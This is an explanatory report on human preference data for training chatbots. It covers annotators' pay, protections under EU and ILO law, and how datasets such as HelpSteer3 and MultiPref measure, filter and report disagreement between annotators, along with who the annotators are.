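Whether lower turnover improves labels, as step 3 assumes, depends on what the labels are for. Someone who has worked with the guidelines for weeks will probably apply them more consistently than a newcomer, which helps if annotators are meant to apply the company's policy. If they are meant to show what a community thinks, a small group of long-serving annotators who have adopted the laboratory's outlook may be worse than a regular intake of new ones.

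None of these three experiments involved comparing chatbot answers, and most crowdwork of that period consisted of short, low-paid tasks. A laboratory could test how pay affects such comparisons by paying two randomly chosen groups different rates for the same 1,000 comparisons, with some clear errors planted among the responses.

The argument is stronger for the method of payment than for the amount. At $0.75 per comparison, someone who decides in two minutes earns $22.50 an hour, while someone who takes five minutes to check a date that looks wrong earns $9. Piece rates therefore reduce hourly pay for annotators who take the care that the guidelines require. Paying for time removes this penalty but also pays people who dawdle, so the organiser still needs to check the work.

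### The argument from fairness

Another argument for rules on pay holds even if pay has no effect on the accuracy of the labels. An organisation that requires people to take a course, read 80 pages of guidelines and judge 40 comparisons has used their time, whatever it later does with the results. It should therefore pay everyone who did this in good faith for all of that time, at a rate that someone working full time could live on.

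Its last step is the most contested. Many annotators work a few hours a week alongside another job, and some would prefer a badly paid task to none. A high pay floor could also push laboratories towards AI feedback, which is far cheaper, or towards countries with a lower floor. The claim that required work deserves some pay is much harder to dispute.

Another objection is that wages should be set by law and collective bargaining, not by a standards committee. Legislators answer to voters and unions answer to their members, but a committee made up largely of laboratories and vendors answers to neither group. A pay floor set by the buyers of labour might also become what most workers are paid.

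The objection is strong against a wage floor but weak against disclosure, because publishing what annotators earn doesn't set anyone's wage and gives unions and legislators figures they now lack. Rules on paid training and rejected work fall somewhere in between, since they determine which hours count as work but not the hourly rate. At present, vendors' own contracts usually determine which hours count.

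### What guidance and law already provide

Voluntary guidance already goes beyond most contracts. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and campaign groups, published its *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* in 2022 for annotation and similar jobs, which it calls "data enrichment". It asks developers to pay everyone above the local living wage, run a pilot before the main project, and give workers tested instructions and a regular way to communicate. Fairwork groups its principles under pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. For online work, it expects platforms to pay on time and for all completed work.

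The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to platforms that use automated monitoring or decision-making to organise paid work, whether online or in person. An annotation vendor whose software assigns and times tasks would probably qualify. Coverage depends on where the annotator works, so the directive covers someone in Lisbon who works for a vendor in San Francisco, but not someone in Nairobi who works for a vendor in Berlin.

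Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had counted three, which were Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth was apparently Lithuania, based on the list in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. An EU directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so most annotators in the EU can't yet rely on this one against a vendor.

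The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate, adopted a treaty on the same subject in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty with binding labour standards for gig work. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), also called Convention No. 193, takes effect a year after two countries have ratified it, so it could not have been in force by December 2026. It binds only the countries that ratify it. Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* reports that the United States, where Scale and Surge are based, was one of eight countries that voted against it.

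| | EU directive | ILO convention |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay | No floor of its own, but annotators who count as employees gain the national minimum wage | Minimum wage for employees; countries must consider extending it to others |
| Refusal to pay | Written reasons, and a reply to any request for review within two weeks | Review on request if a platform withholds an amount that is due |
| Suspension or removal | A human being must decide and the platform must give written reasons | Explanation and review on request, with "appropriate human involvement" |
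| Psychological risk | Platforms must assess the risk that their automated systems pose to employees | Countries must act to prevent work-related illness |
| Status in early December 2026 | Four countries met the deadline | Not in force |

Much therefore depends on whether annotators are employees. Under the directive, courts presume that they are if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The convention does not interfere with self-employment, as the ILO explains in its questions and answers, reposted by eTrade for all.

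Both texts leave gaps that a standard could fill. The convention requires platforms to pay in full whatever is "due" under law or contract, so arguably nothing is due for rejected comparisons if the contract provides no pay for them. OnLabor's *Making Gig Work Pay* concedes that the convention also doesn't directly address waiting time, but argues that older ILO treaties on working hours already cover it. The directive requires platforms to give reasons for refusing payment but doesn't specify which reasons are good enough.

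### Disturbing material and time limits

Annotators who judge safety have to read content the model should not produce. In January 2025, six people who had worked on Outlier, a Scale platform, sued the company over severe psychological harm. *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit* quotes their description of the content as "deeply unsettling, often traumatic". According to King & Siegel, the workers said they had to write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate safeguards. Scale disputed these claims too.

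Letting annotators skip distressing items is a simple protection. *CommunityBench* warned its annotators that the material from Reddit might be sensitive and let them skip anything uncomfortable without penalty. Under a piece rate, however, an annotator who reads for a minute, finds a description of abuse and skips the item earns nothing for that minute. Annotators must therefore be paid for the time they spend reading items they skip, and skipping must not lower their ratings.

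Skipping also changes the data. If the people most upset by violent content skip it, the labels on violence will come from those who mind it least. Annotators should still be free to skip, but the organiser should record how often they skipped each type of item, so that users of the dataset know.

Strict time limits harm both pay and accuracy. If a vendor pays for only three minutes per comparison, an annotator who needs six minutes to check one earns half the posted rate. McKinney's complaint suggests that Scale limited pay in this way, using its own time estimates. The organiser could avoid this by timing a pilot and revising the allowance when careful annotators' logged times regularly exceed it.

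### Losing an account

Removal from a platform ends an annotator's income at once, and the decision may be wrong. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those, or about one in seven respondents, were later cleared. The survey wasn't about annotators, whose rate could be higher or lower.

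Vendors that leave such decisions to software also take a legal risk. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

When an annotator appeals a deactivation, the vendor may still owe them for finished work. That debt shouldn't depend on the outcome of the appeal unless the vendor has evidence of fraud. The vendor may also have discarded all of the annotator's labels. If the appeal succeeds, it should restore them, because otherwise the dataset would still reflect a decision the vendor has withdrawn.

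### Clauses on pay and conditions

The laboratory seldom pays annotators itself, so most of these requirements would reach vendors through their contracts.

| The organisation shall | An auditor would |
|---|---|
| Report the median and tenth-percentile effective hourly pay for each country | Recompute both from payment records and time logs |
| Pay for required training, reading and waiting | Match training records with payments |
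| Pay at least a local living wage for all working time, and name the source of the figure | Look for annotators below the published figure |
| Pay for work done in good faith, whether or not it uses the labels | Sample rejected labels and look for payment or evidence of bad faith |
| Base time allowances on measured times, and not cut pay when a careful judgement takes longer | Compare allowances with the logs |
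| Warn of disturbing material, and let annotators skip it without losing pay or standing | Read the warnings, and check payments and ratings after skipped items |
| Have a person decide on every suspension, give written reasons by the day it takes effect, and answer appeals within two weeks | Sample suspensions and compare the dates |

The tenth percentile is the pay level that at most one annotator in ten falls below. It is needed because a median can hide very low pay. A vendor that pays one in eight annotators $4 an hour and the rest $20 has a median of $20 and a tenth percentile of $4. European Union rules will require platforms to disclose average income and weekly hours to authorities and workers' representatives on request, so vendors there will need much of the underlying data anyway. But those averages cover only people who work regularly, and the public won't see them.

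The result also depends on whom the vendor counts. If 15 of every 100 people complete unpaid training and then leave or fail the test, the tenth percentile is zero. A vendor could hide this by counting only those who went on to paid work. The standard should include everyone who did any required work, which would also give vendors a reason to keep unpaid tests short. Very small groups need an exception, since the tenth percentile of three people would nearly reveal one person's income. *GENDIS* similarly describes its annotators' backgrounds only by country team, so that nobody can identify them.

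Time logs are imperfect evidence of hours worked. They miss the time an annotator spends reading guidelines on paper, and they count a lunch break as work if the page stays open. The standard would have to set a rule for idle time, such as excluding any beyond ten minutes. An auditor could also ask a sample of annotators whether their logged hours are accurate.

The standard also needs to define "good faith", or vendors will reject work by calling it bad faith. The software for crowdsourced speech tests already separates the decision to pay for a rating from the decision to use it. The standard could likewise require vendors to pay anyone who opened both responses and passed the checks for clear errors, unless there is evidence of random clicking or undeclared AI use.

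These rules would make each usable label more expensive. In the opening example, paying for the 40 minutes of training at $15 an hour and for the four rejected comparisons raises the total from $27 to $40, and the cost per usable label from $0.75 to about $1.11. If the annotator stays for 400 comparisons, the cost per usable label rises only to about $0.86, because the training is spread over more work. The rules would therefore add much less per label for a vendor that keeps its annotators than for one that replaces them every week.

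A committee is most likely to reject the living-wage floor, because this clause rests on the fairness argument and is the most directly open to the objection about who should set wages. It is also the hardest to calculate. WageIndicator's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* links to a separate "Living Tariff" for gig workers and freelancers, who often cover their own equipment, insurance and unpaid leave and so need more per hour than employees. If the committee left the floor out, a laboratory could still write one into its contracts and use the disclosed figures to check that it is met. With a floor of $12, the pay of the annotator in the opening example would fall short by almost $2 an hour, although the work was advertised at $15.

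## How disagreement between annotators is handled and reported

Annotators who are well paid and have passed every test still disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people judged each comparison. After excluding cases where everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference, they still found that annotators favoured different responses in 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. A laboratory can resolve these disagreements, average them, delete them or keep them.

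### Why annotators disagree

Disagreements have at least four causes, and each calls for a different response. The prompts in the table come from Zhang and colleagues, but the annotators' oversight in the first example and the gap in the guidelines in the second are hypothetical.

| Cause | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A user asks for a way to find a "generator" in modular arithmetic. One response offers the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers, and some annotators don't notice. | Correct the label |
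| Unclear instructions | A user wants ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response helps and the other refuses, and the guidelines don't cover the case. | Amend the guidelines and label again |
| Ambiguous prompt | A user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response describes the server's virtues, and the other shows a command prompt and waits. | Record both readings |
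| Taste or values | A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response takes 356 words and the other 53. | Keep the split if the labels are meant to show people's views |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements they classified and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors played a part in 14% and 24%. One disagreement could have several causes. Three researchers identified the causes by reading 50 comparisons per dataset, without asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately with each other. An error in number theory, for example, is easier to miss than a difference in length, so the true share of errors may be higher.

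Written reasons help to distinguish the causes of disagreement. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the documentation page for the released data, includes a prompt for a program that reverses each word and then inserts "the first letter of each word" between the other letters. One annotator wrote that the code was wrong because it used the first letter of the reversed word. Another called the code fully correct and noted that the prompt could mean either letter. These comments show that the prompt was ambiguous, whereas the verdicts alone would suggest that one annotator had made a mistake.

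### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of comparisons on which two annotators give the same label. It flatters annotators because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement and pe is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators choose between A and B and each picks A half the time, pe is 0.5. Raw agreement of 80% then gives (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

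The same 80% agreement can be slightly worse than chance. If both annotators pick A 90% of the time, perhaps because A always comes from the stronger model, they would agree on 82% of comparisons by chance, and kappa would be about −0.11.

On a scale with several strengths of preference, a weighted kappa penalises large differences more than small ones. The agreement score falls slightly if two annotators prefer the same response but one rates it "slightly better" and the other "much better", and falls much further if they rate opposite responses "much better".

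Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. In the first example, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5, which is again 0.6. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing judgments, so it suits preference data, in which each annotator sees only a fraction of the comparisons.

None of these statistics measures whether the labels are right. For the reasons Coyne gives, a low value is a warning only if annotators are applying a policy or judging facts.

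### Six treatments of the same five labels

Suppose five annotators compare two responses on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better) and answer −3, −2, +2, +2 and +3. The result depends on how the organiser handles this disagreement.

| Treatment | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator per comparison | Response 1 or Response 2, depending on who gets the task | Nobody can see the disagreement |
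| Majority vote | Response 2 | A 3–2 split looks the same as 5–0 |
| Adjudication | Whatever the adjudicator decides | One person's judgement replaces five |
| Weighting by estimated reliability | Usually Response 2, but Response 1 if the two dissenters have much better records | A consistent minority looks unreliable |
| Discarding contested comparisons | No label | Mostly easy cases remain |
| Keeping the distribution | 60% for Response 2 | Mistakes stay in along with opinions |

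*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes a single "hard" label, usually chosen by majority vote, as more common than a "soft" label, which keeps the distribution of annotators' responses.

Reliability weighting refines the majority vote. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. It starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates how often each annotator agrees with them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to annotators who agreed more often, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. In the simplest case, with two equally likely answers, an annotator who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). That is 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one annotator of the first kind outvotes five of the second.

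This method works well if some annotators are careless and every comparison has a right answer. But if 60 of 100 annotators always prefer short responses and the other 40 always prefer long ones, the method rates the 40 as always wrong. It may even count their votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

### How HelpSteer3-Preference filtered its labels

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference combines discarding with averaging. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each comparison independently on the −3 to 3 scale, which has no zero. They then processed the labels in four steps:

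1. They removed every comparison in which anyone had answered that neither response was valid.
2. They kept the three labels that were closest to each other.
3. They removed the comparison if those three labels differed by more than 2.
4. They averaged the three and rounded the result to a whole number.

In the example above, the three closest labels are +2, +2 and +3. Their average is 2.33, so the published value is +2, "Response 2 is better". The average of all five labels is 0.4, which would round to 0, a tie. According to NVIDIA, the release contains at most three individual labels per comparison, so the two people who preferred Response 1 are also missing from the public data, and anyone who checked the file would find three annotators in close agreement.

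The third step is also weaker than it looks, because a comparison with five labels always passes it, however much the annotators disagreed. No label can be zero, so at least three of the five must have the same sign, and labels with the same sign never differ by more than 2. A comparison with only the labels −3, +2 and +2 fails, but it would pass if two more annotators answered −2 and +3.

After filtering, the weighted kappa was 0.890, which Wang and colleagues credit to strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering itself. But if five annotators clicked at random, keeping only their three closest labels would still give a weighted kappa above 0.8, so the kappa after filtering isn't good evidence of how well HelpSteer3's annotators did. Reward models trained on their labels scored well on independent tests, which shows that the annotators did far better than random clicking.

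Wang and colleagues reported agreement at each stage for HelpSteer2-Preference, the previous dataset. The first count in the table is estimated from their statement that they removed 10% of comparisons because annotators differed widely.

| Stage | Comparisons | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | About 10,100 | 0.489 |
| Three closest labels kept, wide differences removed | 9,125 | 0.843 |
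| Averages of zero removed | 7,118 | 0.878 |

Excluding about 30% of the comparisons from reward model training raised agreement from moderate to strong without changing any annotator's judgments. The main text of HelpSteer3-Preference gives neither the raw agreement nor the number of comparisons removed.

Wang and colleagues argue that a wide difference between annotators suggests that a task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. A team may well get a better reward model by filtering out such cases, but a buyer needs the figures from before filtering to know how often people disagreed about this kind of task.

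### An alpha with no stage attached

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 3,725 comparisons that cover text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students judged each comparison against a written criterion. The team removed 23% of the original items because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15%, or about 900 items, because the annotators could not reach a consensus.

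Jin and colleagues report an alpha of 0.701 but don't say whether they calculated it before or after removing the 15%. The difference can be large. If two annotators agree on 80 of 100 evenly balanced comparisons and the organiser drops ten of the 20 on which they disagreed, kappa rises from 0.6 to 0.78.

Removing disputed items is easier to defend in a benchmark than in training data. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for general benchmarks, because scoring a disputed item against one official answer penalises models for a reasonable choice, such as asking the user what an ambiguous prompt means. The remaining items still overstate how often people agree.

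### What a 60/40 split does to a reward model

If 60% of annotators prefer A to B and the laboratory records that share, the reward model fits the data best when it scores A higher than B by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the laboratory records only the majority label, a wider gap always fits better.

| Gap in favour of A | Loss with one majority label for A | Loss with the 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|
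| 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

When the reward model scores A 4 points higher than B, it predicts that 98% of people prefer A. This prediction has a low loss if the model is trained on the majority label, but a much higher loss if the training data includes the votes of the 40% who chose B. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce whatever scores highest, so an exaggerated gap on length or tone can make a modest majority's preference the chatbot's standard style.

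This calculation treats each comparison on its own. A real reward model has to predict preferences for responses it has never seen, so keeping the split may have less effect in practice.

### Experiments that compare treatments

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on either majority labels or every annotator's label. On MultiPref comparisons where annotators agreed, the majority-label model gave the preferred response an average probability of 79%, and the all-label model gave it 67%. But both models also predicted clear winners where annotators were divided. Training on all the labels made the model less confident in general, but did not enable it to distinguish contested comparisons from the rest.

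They then trained a model that predicts both an average score and a spread for each response, and measured how often it ranked a random contested comparison as more divisive than a random agreed one. Guessing would give 50%. The ordinary models scored 44% to 49%, and the new one scored 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. The new model predicted annotators' choices about as accurately as the ordinary ones. Keeping individual labels therefore helped identify contested comparisons, but only with a training method that could use those labels.

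Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied a disagreement with a known cause. In Anthropic's early dataset, annotators judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

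| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per response | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, a range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model scores a response cautiously when the labels conflict. That caution explains the difference in results, because the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time when it used its average score instead. The method also detected that the combined labels mixed different aims. In one version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the combined set.

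A laboratory that knows which criterion the annotator applied for each label can train a separate model for each criterion and choose how to combine them. Siththaranjan and colleagues offer their method for cases where nobody recorded the criterion. It is much simpler for a standard to require that the criterion be recorded with each label.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of ways to handle disagreement, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, with about three people rating each response. They processed the toxicity ratings in five ways, used each version to train seven language models with DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity.

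| Treatment of the ratings | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting. But averaging did almost as well, and like majority voting it leaves only one value per response. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using everyone's ratings than for keeping the disagreement visible. The amount of data may also matter, since people disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 responses and requiring full agreement would leave only about 260. The study also used ratings of single responses, and a less toxic model isn't necessarily closer to what the raters wanted.

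Results from other kinds of labelling are mixed. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) covers arguments with an unstated part. In that paper, a model trained on label distributions found 70.6% of the implicit cases, compared with 60.8% for one trained on majority votes. The two models also had different training objectives, which may explain some of the gain. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which covers sexism in Arabic comments, learning from disagreement had more effect on which comments the model got right than on how closely it matched annotators overall.

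Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, found that how a laboratory records disagreement can affect model performance. When each image had only a few labels, a model trained on individual votes did better than one trained on the share of votes each label received. The two methods performed equally well when every image had many labels. A laboratory can always compute shares from individual votes, but it can't recover the votes if it stores only a rounded average or a percentage.

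### What a percentage leaves out

The share of annotators who prefer each answer shows how many disagreed, but not how much the choice mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. If 80% prefer answers without it, the reward model learns to favour answers that leave it out, even if the laboratory keeps the 80/20 split.

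Suppose mentioning the grant is worth 10 points to each low-income student, who make up 20% of the students, and −1 point to each of the others. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so the chatbot should probably mention it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no number of plain comparisons can reveal which response has the higher average benefit. Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response helps a little, though one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

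A share also doesn't show who disagreed. If 60% of annotators prefer the shorter answer to one prompt and 60% prefer the franker answer to another, these could be the same people or largely different ones. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, note that infinitely many combinations of individual preferences fit the same shares. They train several reward models so that if 60% of annotators prefer an answer, models with 60% of the total weight prefer it too. This reproduces the split without annotators' identities, but it can't identify which annotators agreed with each other across prompts. To study those groups, researchers need each label to include a code for the annotator who gave it.

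### When adjudication is the better choice

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when the uncertainty is genuine, the distribution of labels is itself the correct answer. But a split over a company's policy usually doesn't reflect genuine uncertainty. If the policy bans advice on drug doses and two of five annotators miss a dose in the third paragraph, the response still breaks the policy, and a model trained on the 3–2 split would learn to follow the ban less strictly.

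Since annotators here only stand in for the designers, an adjudicator who speaks for the designers can overrule them. Adjudication can also be efficient. Suppose each annotator applies the policy correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. Three annotators will be unanimous on 52% of comparisons, and more than 98% of those unanimous judgments will be right. A majority vote gets 89.6% of all comparisons right. If an adjudicator who is right 95% of the time decides the split cases instead, 96.8% of all comparisons will be right.

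Real annotators tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Unanimous cases also need occasional checks, since all the annotators may have misread the same rule. The adjudicator's reasons are useful too, because repeated splits over one rule show that the guidelines need a new example.

Adjudication is a problem if the labels are supposed to show what people think. An adjudicator who rules that the 53-word answer about necklaces is better replaces the five annotators' opinions with a sixth. China's arbitrators can do this whenever annotators disagree, whatever the labels are for. A preference-data standard should allow adjudication only where the organisation has declared that annotators apply a policy or establish a fact, and it should require the adjudicator to cite the rule or evidence behind each decision.

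### Clauses on disagreement

The evidence doesn't favour one treatment for every purpose, so a standard shouldn't prescribe one. It can require enough information for someone else to see what the treatment did. The organisation shall:

- collect at least three independent labels on a random 2% of comparisons, and on at least 300, chosen before labelling begins;
- keep every raw label, with a code for the annotator and any reason given, even if it later removes or overrules the label;
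- report agreement before and after each filter, and name the statistic and the labels it covers;
- report how many labels and comparisons it removed at each step, and why;
- record the original labels, the adjudicator and the grounds for every adjudicated comparison.

In a dataset of 50,000 comparisons, the first clause applies to 1,000. If the other comparisons have one label each, the clause adds 2,000 labels. At $1 per label, this adds $2,000, or 4%, to the cost. If pairs of annotators agree 80% of the time, the estimate of their agreement rate will be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points, or about 0.05 in kappa.

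Three labels per comparison are enough to estimate agreement across a dataset, but they give little information about any one comparison. If people are divided 60/40, three annotators will be unanimous 28% of the time, and five will be 9% of the time. A company that wants to train on the distribution of views therefore needs more labels than the clause requires.

An auditor who has the raw labels can rerun the filter and check whether the result matches the delivered dataset. The counts should also add up, because every comparison collected must either appear in the delivered dataset or be listed with a reason for its removal. "Low quality" is too vague a reason, since it could mean a broken response, a careless annotator or an unpopular opinion.

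The retention clause is probably the most useful of these. The public versions of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally contained only combined labels. Zhang and colleagues could study the disagreements because the creators of both datasets had kept the individual labels, which Zhang's team then released. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) later turned individual labels from MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 into shares and used them to train reward models. Researchers using HelpSteer3's public file can recover at most three votes per comparison. In the example with five labels, they would find a unanimous preference for Response 2.

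## Who the annotators are

A 60/40 split describes the annotators who judged a comparison and may not describe anyone else. People who worry about this often ask for a "more representative" workforce, which can mean several things. Coyne calls a pool diverse if it contains a wide range of relevant differences, and representative if its make-up roughly matches the population's. Ten Catholics, ten Muslims, ten Hindus and ten atheists would be a diverse pool for judging jokes about religion, but they wouldn't represent Italy or India. Companies can also simply describe their annotators, or give some groups' labels more weight.

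| Demand | What the company does | Purpose that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Publishes who gave the labels | Any, since readers need it to interpret the labels |
| Diversity | Recruits people who differ in ways that matter to the task | Finding harms that only some people would notice |
| Representation | Matches the pool to a population that it names | Measuring that population's views, or letting a panel decide on its behalf |
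| Weighting | Counts some groups' labels more heavily | Correcting a pool that doesn't match, or giving a minority more say |

Coyne considers demands for diversity and representation misplaced if annotators only apply the company's policy, and in that case would even expect the pool to resemble the designers. A description of the annotators still helps, because someone who reads the guidelines in their third language may misapply them.

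Pollsters weight responses to restore a population's true proportions, but a developer may weight them to depart from those proportions. Coyne cites "jury learning", a method in which the developer chooses which groups decide and in what proportions.

### What companies and researchers disclose

OpenAI sent InstructGPT's annotators a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. In the published table, 22% are Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with seven other nationalities at 5% each. These percentages fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person of each other nationality. If the team had exactly 40 members, the true Filipino share could be from 10% to 65%, depending on how many of the other 22 were Filipino.

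Wang and colleagues provide a table showing where HelpSteer3-Preference's more than 6,400 annotators were located for each type of task. The total of 77 countries or regions is slightly too high because it counts the United Kingdom twice, as GB and UK, and Greece twice, as GR and EL. For general tasks, 57.3% of annotators were in the United States, 16.9% in the UK, 10.8% in Canada and the other 15% elsewhere. For programming tasks, 25.3% were in the United States, 19.9% in India and 15.4% in Egypt. The table covers only location, not age or gender.

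Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) disclose much more in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Their 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, and each rating is linked to a pseudonymous code and a detailed profile. They recruited 300 people in the UK and 300 in the United States to match simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Both samples were still somewhat skewed, and they could only partly correct this. Participants in the dataset as a whole are disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them speak English.

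Community Alignment had 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose the response they preferred. Zhang and colleagues also built a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they reserve the word "representative" for their separate survey of 15,000 people, which also matched each country's population on education and region. PRISM's "representative" samples match only age, gender and ethnicity. A buyer who sees the word "representative" therefore needs to ask which attributes the organiser matched, and to which population.

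Some datasets have fewer people but many more labels per item. DICES-350 contains safety judgements on 350 conversations with AI systems. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has 36,050 labels from 104 people after the removal of low-quality annotators, or about 103 per conversation. The dataset also records each annotator's age, gender, race and education, so researchers can compare how groups judged the same conversation, which is impossible when each comparison has a single label.

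### Groups that judge differently

Ali and colleagues collected ratings in the United States and Germany and found that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27% higher than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings and probably refer to odds. If a woman had a 50% chance of giving a toxicity rating above some point on the scale, a man's chance would then be about 45%.

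The researchers looked for differences in five qualities by gender, age, politics and ethnicity. Seven of the 20 possible differences were statistically significant. For helpfulness, the quality closest to an ordinary preference, only the age difference was significant.

They also trained models on each group's ratings. On average, models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity (out of 100) than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. In each comparison, the stricter group's ratings produced the model with the better score. These differences were smaller than the gap of about 8 points between models trained on every rating and models trained on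 the majority vote.

A much more lopsided workforce has larger effects. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback based on real survey answers. One copy learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, the other from the reverse. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the two parties' supporters differ widely. The copies chose different answers on 41% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B.

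Some of that divergence may be due to chance, since two training runs on identical feedback can also differ. But in all five runs for each model, the average difference was in the expected political direction. With lighter training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral disagreed on less than 4% of questions.

In a further test on a smaller model, the two copies gave different answers to 31.9% of questions when their feedback came from entirely separate audiences. The figure fell to 16.9% when half of the feedback came from the general population, and to 3.8% when all of it did. Because both copies learned from the same population in that last condition, 3.8% is also a rough estimate of the divergence that chance alone produces. Törnberg and colleagues ran each condition only once.

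### Why demographics still predict so little

Other researchers have tried to predict individual labels from demographics, mostly with little success. Orlikowski and colleagues trained a language model to predict how an individual annotator would rate a text for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. Adding the annotator's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions somewhat, but an ID for each annotator improved them far more. For annotators the model hadn't seen in training, demographic details barely improved predictions over using the text alone.

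*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from four datasets on offensive and hateful language. One is POPQUORN, whose annotators matched the US population on sex, age and race (*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, 2023). The original analysis found systematic differences by age, gender, race and education. When Maurer and colleagues reanalysed POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and allowed for each annotator's tendency to rate high or low, no difference remained for any demographic attribute on its own.

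The reason may be that each of the 262 annotators gave about 50 ratings. Treating one annotator's ratings as the views of 50 people can make a few unusual individuals look like a group difference.

However, Maurer and colleagues found differences on particular kinds of text, which averaging over all texts can hide. In POPQUORN, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. In another dataset, women's ratings appeared to be higher for texts with slurs related to prostitution.

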